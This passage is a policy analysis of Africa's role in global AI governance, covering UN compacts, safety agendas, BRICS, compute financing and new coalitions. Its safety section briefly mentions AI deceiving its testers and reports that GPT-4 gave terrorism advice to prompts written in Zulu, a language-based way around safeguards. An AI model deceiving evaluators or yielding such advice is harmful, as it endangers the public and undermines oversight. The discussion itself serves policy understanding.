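The results in the Global Digital Compact were more mixed. Alison Gillwald, then executive director of Research ICT Africa, wrote in the institute's *Harnessing global cooperation* that the final version showed "a significant erosion of principles of equity, redress" and of commitments to solidarity funding outside AI. The institute had contributed to the consultations, so this is the view of a participant who wanted more. Gillwald also thought it "perhaps a triumph" that governments agreed on anything, given the state of relations between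 them.

The Compact kept only a weak provision on funding for AI itself. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had pointed out that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country. In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary financing options that took the body's proposed global fund into account, but they put in no money.

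African states did act together at the end. When Russia tried to amend the Pact on the day of its adoption in September 2024, the Republic of Congo, speaking for the African group, moved that the Assembly not consider the amendment. The Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7. This shows what a bloc of 54 votes can do in the General Assembly, though here the bloc was protecting a finished text.

SAIIA's own comment on the outcome is Njeri Mwagiru's short article *The Pact for the Future*. Mwagiru welcomes the Pact as "a meaningful step" and notes that its 56 actions are not legally binding on states and lack comprehensive means of enforcement. Both points are fair. The article covers everything from nuclear weapons to space and describes the Digital Compact only briefly. Mwagiru does not discuss what African negotiators wanted from the Compact or what they gave up, so Gillwald's single sentence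 is more useful on this question than anything SAIIA has published.

The New Delhi Declaration contains very few commitments that African governments could hold anyone to. It "takes note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, which it describes as voluntary and non-binding, and it presents most of its other initiatives in similar terms. It specifies no funding or deadlines. Fortune described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

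### Whose harms count as safety?

The argument over the word "safety" is also about the agenda, and some African researchers think it matters more than the number of seats. Orembo distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks are things a powerful system might be able to do, such as deceive its testers or help someone build a biological weapon. Deployment risks depend on where and how people use a system, and Orembo's examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and an automated welfare system with no way to appeal.

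Government AI safety institutes mostly test for the first kind. Orembo argues that a model could pass all of their tests and still do harm in Nairobi, because the usual remedies depend on working courts, a data protection authority with real powers and a press that can expose failures. Transparency reports, for example, achieve little if nobody can act on them.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a paper published in August 2025, defines safety even more broadly, to include deepfakes in elections, job losses, the shortage of compute and the environmental costs of AI. If safety covers every way AI could be bad for Africa, a safety institute with a dozen staff won't know where to begin, and a foreign government can agree with the whole list without doing anything.

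Other researchers reply that the frontier risks reach Africa too. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) expect the effects of advanced AI to be disproportionately severe there, because misuse does most damage where people are least prepared for it. They don't quantify this, and it is more a reasonable expectation than a finding. They also worry that African leaders have paid more attention to bias than to manipulation, armed conflict or attacks on infrastructure.

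Their best example shows that the two kinds of risk overlap. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, gave advice on committing terrorism when users wrote to it in Zulu. This was the kind of dangerous failure that safety institutes look for, and it happened in a language the developers had paid too little attention to. Anyone with a translation tool could have exploited it. African governments therefore have a stronger case for testing in African languages than fairness alone would provide, because London and Washington are also less safe without it.

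The UN scientific panel seems to have accepted part of the African argument. Nalwoga had called its first report a "crucial test" of whether African priorities would register. According to Orembo, the preliminary version presented in Geneva found that AI's risks fall disproportionately on the Global South and that systems are least predictable in places with few resources. Its example was machine translation that mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. One of the panel's African members, Vukosi Marivate, co-founded a volunteer project on language technology for African languages, but nothing published so far shows who added the example.

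African countries still have little access to the testing. Wiaterek and colleagues wrote in 2025 of Africa's "exclusion" from the international network of AI safety institutes. That was too strong, since Kenya takes part, but it is the only one of Africa's 54 countries that does. The others have to rely on evidence that foreigners gathered abroad.

Holding the summit in India, a Global South country, did not settle the argument in Africa's favour. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the word "safety". Its section on secure and trusted AI recommends technical solutions and voluntary, industry-led measures, and mentions neither biological weapons nor unfair credit scoring.

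### The US–China talks

In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China, which host most of the world's AI compute, began their own talks on AI. Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

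Only the United States and China take part in these talks, so no African government has a seat. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue leave out military AI, so African states cannot raise it there either. A promise between Washington and Beijing about their own weapons would place no duties on African states, but those states would have a stake in the incident channel. If an AI system caused damage across borders, African hospitals or banks could be among the victims, and their governments would have to wait for Washington or Beijing to tell them what had happened.

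## What would equal participation require?

Governments of the global majority gave their most complete answer in July 2025, when the BRICS leaders agreed a statement on the global governance of AI. They want the United Nations, where every state has a seat, at the centre of rule-making. They want poorer countries to get AI technology, its "critical components" and the money to pay for them. They also defend each country's right to write its own AI regulations and build its own industry, which they link to a right to development.

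The BRICS leaders' position is milder than the SAIIA op-ed suggests. The op-ed describes it as a demand to anchor governance in the UN "rather than OECD-led bodies", but the leaders never mention the OECD. They also accept that regional and multi-stakeholder frameworks have a complementary role, and they endorse UNESCO's Recommendation.

Some of their demands also conflict. The leaders warn against "regulatory fragmentation" while defending every state's right to regulate as it likes. The op-ed argues that BRICS members regulate differently on purpose, because their capacities are so unequal, and concludes that they should bargain together rather than seek a common rulebook. That is realistic, but without a common rulebook BRICS governments can only ask for better terms, because they have no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, which companies must comply with to reach EU customers.

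A seat at the UN also helps a government only if it attends. The BRICS guidelines leave out military AI, although Tombe and Kilungu consider autonomous weapons perhaps the strongest case for global rules, given the use of drones in the Sahel and the Horn of Africa. Governments discuss these weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Only 25 African states belong to it, and Tombe and Kilungu count 17 at its meetings in 2024. The European Union attended as an observer, but the African Union did not, and Tombe and Kilungu mention nothing that prevented it from attending.

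### Sovereignty for whom?

Hofmeyr and colleagues feared that governments would use their digital powers against their own citizens, and Kenya offers a recent example. During the 2024 protests against a tax bill, activists built a chatbot that explained the bill clause by clause, while networks of new accounts pushed pro-government hashtags and AI-generated pictures of protesters waving Russian flags. Tombe and Kilungu blame the state for this campaign, though the details they give show that it was coordinated, not who paid for it. They also make the more serious claims that the government ordered an internet shutdown and that Kenya's human rights commission has recorded 82 detentions since June 2024, with at least 29 people still missing in early 2025.

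Tombe and Kilungu conclude that global rules are necessary but won't be enough without strong national institutions. They want AI oversight bodies that are independent of government, which the African Union's continental AI strategy also calls for. They found no such bodies. Kenya's AI task force, the working group in Mauritius and the councils in Zambia and Egypt all belong to the governments they might need to investigate. Where money is short, Tombe and Kilungu would accept making an existing institution independent. The commentary in T20 South Africa's *From digital dependence to digital sovereignty* similarly defines sovereignty as autonomy and calls for independent oversight of both companies and states. The BRICS leaders ask for independent audits of bias but name no body that could investigate a government.

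Bagwandeen and colleagues point out that African Union doctrine already bars states from using sovereignty as a shield for mass atrocities or grave violations of the Union's norms. An internet shutdown is probably not serious enough to count as either.

A submission to the UN's Global Dialogue, published by the Global Center on AI Governance, offers a more practical answer. In it, the African Observatory on Responsible AI asks for red lines based on human rights, ideally in a global convention. It suggests that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights advise on applying existing norms, and that Africa's national human rights institutions help enforce them. Governments would find it harder to dismiss the work of these bodies as foreign interference. But they would still have to consent to the convention, which the Observatory admits is difficult in the present political climate.

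### Speaking together

Mzinyati and Cloete want SADC governments to present their positions internationally through the African Digital Compact. They propose that governments, companies, academics and civil society first agree on regional positions at the Southern Africa Internet Governance Forum, then take them to the African and global versions of that forum. This would take officials' time but little money. However, these forums are for discussion and do not adopt rules, so foreign ministries would still have to take the positions into the UN negotiations. The proposal would make the 16 governments less likely to arrive with separate positions or none at all.

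African states might not hold to a common position. Bagwandeen and colleagues describe the African Union as 55 diverse states with varying economic interests and few resources for coordinating policy. When the UN General Assembly voted on Russia's invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, Kenya supported the resolution and South Africa abstained, though both appealed to sovereignty and international law. States could likewise agree on the principles in a compact and then use them to justify opposite votes on AI.

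Bagwandeen and colleagues also give examples of African coordination that worked. The three African members of the UN Security Council increasingly take common positions and sponsor texts together, although three delegations are much easier to align than 55. A common African position also influenced the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. In South-East Asia, members of the regional bloc ASEAN disagree about China but keep issuing joint statements on the South China Sea because they have fixed procedures for consulting each other. SADC could adopt a similar procedure with little effort by holding a consultation before each UN meeting on AI.

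Mzinyati and Cloete's proposal on the Malabo Convention depends on national governments and parliaments. They want the 11 remaining SADC members to ratify the convention and write it into domestic law within 18 months of an "immediate high-level political mandate", which would mean by May 2027 if counted from their paper's publication. The convention took nine years, from 2014 to 2023, to collect the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force. Ratification might make it easier to share data across borders, which is Mzinyati and Cloete's main subject. But it looks like a poor use of scarce legal staff if the aim is to influence AI rules, because there is so little evidence that foreign governments care who has ratified.

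The travel fund is a better bargain. Mzinyati and Cloete propose regional funds to pay for independent experts and civil society groups to attend international meetings. At, say, $5,000 a trip, sending 50 people to Geneva would cost $250,000. The difficulty is who chooses them. Governments that control the fund may not want to buy a plane ticket for their critics, so the selection would have to be independent. The Observatory asks the UN side to pay for travel instead, and to hold sessions in African cities. This avoids the problem of governments picking their own critics, but it leaves African participation dependent on someone else's budget, and Mzinyati and Cloete warn that reliance on outside funders weakens accountability to citizens. (Their warning is about digital infrastructure, but it applies here too.)

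Mzinyati and Cloete also want digital diplomacy, in which embassies and missions treat digital policy as a priority. Diplomats would work with the International Telecommunication Union on changes to technology standards, so that African countries do not buy equipment that soon becomes obsolete. This would need specialists who stay in their posts for years, and it addresses the shortage of technical staff, while the other proposals only work around it. Neither digital diplomacy nor the travel fund appears in the paper's closing list of recommendations.

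SAIIA's chief executive, Elizabeth Sidiropoulos, made a similar point about staying power at a meeting for African diplomats in Addis Ababa in March 2025 (UNDP, 2025). She called the G20 "a process where successive presidencies build on previous initiatives" and asked for longer-term investment in African capacity. Participants proposed a G20 Africa Secretariat to preserve institutional memory. Such an office could also serve the AI negotiations, because the same small ministries follow both those and the G20.

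### Compute, loans and bargaining

The op-ed's proposals are about hardware and would cost far more. The first is to pool compute regionally by building on the state-owned high-performance computing centre that South Africa already shares with neighbouring countries. The South African government would have to expand the centre, buy the chips and find the electricity, at a time when the state power company, Eskom, projects shortfalls as its coal plants retire. The governments involved would also need rules on who gets computing time. Researchers in Malawi or Lesotho would then depend on the South African government as well as on the American or Chinese chip supplier. This could still count as sovereignty by the op-ed's definition if their governments chose the arrangement and could leave it.

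Small open models are cheaper. The op-ed's example is InkubaLM, a language model for isiZulu, isiXhosa and other African languages that African teams built and own. The BRICS leaders also encourage "resource-efficient, specialized, and open" models. Universities and start-ups could do most of this work with modest public grants. It would give African countries tools for their own languages and, more importantly for rule-making, people who understand how models fail, though not a model comparable to the best American or Chinese ones.

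The op-ed points to China's open-weight systems as a source of stronger models. The author concedes that this provides "one layer only". Chinese companies have begun to hold back their best systems, the models carry assumptions from where they were trained, and they still run on somebody else's chips. A government that adopts Chinese models to escape American cloud companies may therefore end up dependent on both. But two suppliers are better than one, provided the government can move its data and software between them.

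The op-ed proposes collective bargaining to address the problem of price. African governments have some experience with this. In March 2021, the African Union's vaccine purchasing body signed for 220 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine, with an option on 180 million more. Regular deliveries only began that August, long after rich countries had started mass vaccination. Joint buying got African states a contract but not priority in delivery, and the result would probably be much the same with advanced chips. Buying chips jointly would also require finance ministries to commit money together in advance, which is harder than signing a declaration.

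BRICS is an awkward group for this bargaining because South Africa, Ethiopia and Egypt want to buy chips and cloud services cheaply, while China wants to sell them. Its members cannot easily agree on how hard to bargain. An African buyers' group would have less money but clearer interests.

The op-ed's last proposal is to direct lending by the New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded in 2015, towards shared compute. By the end of June 2026 the bank had approved 141 projects worth $44 billion, according to China Radio International's *Die Neue Entwicklungsbank erweitert ihre Zusammenarbeit* (2026). But it had only ten member countries, and Bagwandeen and colleagues note that it lends mainly to its members and treats loans to others as exceptional. Most African states would probably need a member such as South Africa to borrow on their behalf, and South African taxpayers would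 then be responsible for the debt on a facility that other countries use.

Compute would compete with basic services for the bank's loans. Xinhua's *South Africa gets 1-bln-USD loan from BRICS bank for urban infrastructure upgrades* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the bank approved up to $1 billion for water, electricity and waste services in eight South African cities. These cities suffer from water outages, sewage spills and blackouts. A minister would struggle to tell their residents that processors should come first, and a data centre needs reliable water and power anyway.

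The closest the New Development Bank has come to financing AI is a loan of up to $320 million for a Brazilian public hospital that will use it, according to the bank. One of its vice-presidents discussed how lenders could support digital infrastructure in *WAIC Speech* (2026), delivered at an AI conference in Shanghai. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) has gone further, approving $125 million in April 2026 for a 60-megawatt data centre, described in AIIB's *Malaysia*. That loan went to a commercial project with no government as borrower, so it is a precedent for financing data centres but not for sharing them among poor countries.

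### What have the coalitions delivered?

South Africa used its 2025 G20 presidency to set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. At the end of its September meeting in Cape Town, the task force acknowledged an AI for Africa Initiative that the African Union and South Africa had developed. It promised to promote access to computing power, training, data and infrastructure in African countries. But the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025) calls the initiative a "voluntary platform" and encourages voluntary contributions without naming a sum. G20 leaders included the initiative in their Johannesburg declaration that November. Afterwards, TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* asked who would run it and whether it would attract substantial funding.

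The United States then stayed away from the Johannesburg summit. In November 2025, President Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Florida, and the United States took over the G20 presidency the following month. The G20 has no charter that protects members from exclusion, so the country that had championed the initiative could not count on being present to defend it. The African Union has had a permanent seat since 2023, which gives Africa another way to take part, though the Union has fewer staff for this work than a national government with a full foreign ministry.

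The largest sum in this debate comes from the Global AI Summit on Africa, which Rwanda hosted in Kigali in April 2025. Mzinyati and Cloete write that the summit advanced Africa's agenda by "establishing the $60 billion Africa AI Fund", and they want SADC leaders to build on it. They name no contributors or payments. Under the Kigali declaration, the fund would draw on public, private and philanthropic capital, so the $60 billion is a fundraising target. It is more than the New Development Bank approved for all purposes in its first 11 years. SADC governments would be unwise to plan around the money until donors and investors commit it.

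China's new organisation has attracted African governments faster than any of the AI summits did. Ten of the 29 states that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 were African, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards. Fudan University (2026) lists Togo, Sudan and Tanzania among those that signed on 31 July. At least 13 of the 37 states, or 35%, are therefore African. That is above Africa's share of UN membership and nearly three times its share of the signatures at New Delhi in February.

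How much influence these seats carry depends on rules that did not yet exist in August, when the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. If each member gets one vote and the budget does not come mostly from Beijing, African states could have more influence there than at any AI summit so far. If China pays for the secretariat and writes the drafts, the rules will still be written outside Africa.

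The organisation is also hard to reconcile with the BRICS leaders' position a year earlier, which was to avoid duplication in AI governance "at all costs" and to work through the UN. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN Secretary-General attended the signing, but the organisation is separate from the UN.

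BRICS has produced mostly statements. Its foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026, reaffirmed the 2025 text and called for more accessible AI resources, as reported in The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. They also set up a task force on a submarine cable network between member countries. If governments build the network, members will share infrastructure that carries data but does not process it.

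The op-ed expressed hope that the BRICS summit in New Delhi that September would direct the bank's money towards compute. In the declaration, printed in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders did call for greater participation by developing countries, "especially from Africa, Asia and Latin America", in global decision-making. On AI, Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reports only that they recognised its "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. A news summary may miss a technical paragraph, but a commitment to finance shared compute would have been newsworthy. China holds the BRICS presidency in 2027 and could take up the idea, probably with Chinese equipment.

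According to the Observatory, African AI projects repeatedly start from nothing, grow, run out of funds and collapse, and then new ones begin. Its submission therefore favours funding and connecting existing bodies, such as the African Union's development agency and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that has its own AI council. Its one large new proposal is a global fund for compute in the Global South, with particular attention to fragile states. The Observatory would make this fund part of the UN process, whereas the op-ed proposes raising money through BRICS. UN funding could reach countries that the New Development Bank does not serve, but governments have so far put nothing into the fund that the UN's advisory body proposed in 2024.

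The Observatory's least expensive proposal is for the organisers of the Global Dialogue to track and publish whose input shaped the final decisions. This would make participation easier to measure. An African delegation could show its parliament which sentence it had changed, or learn that nobody had used its contribution.
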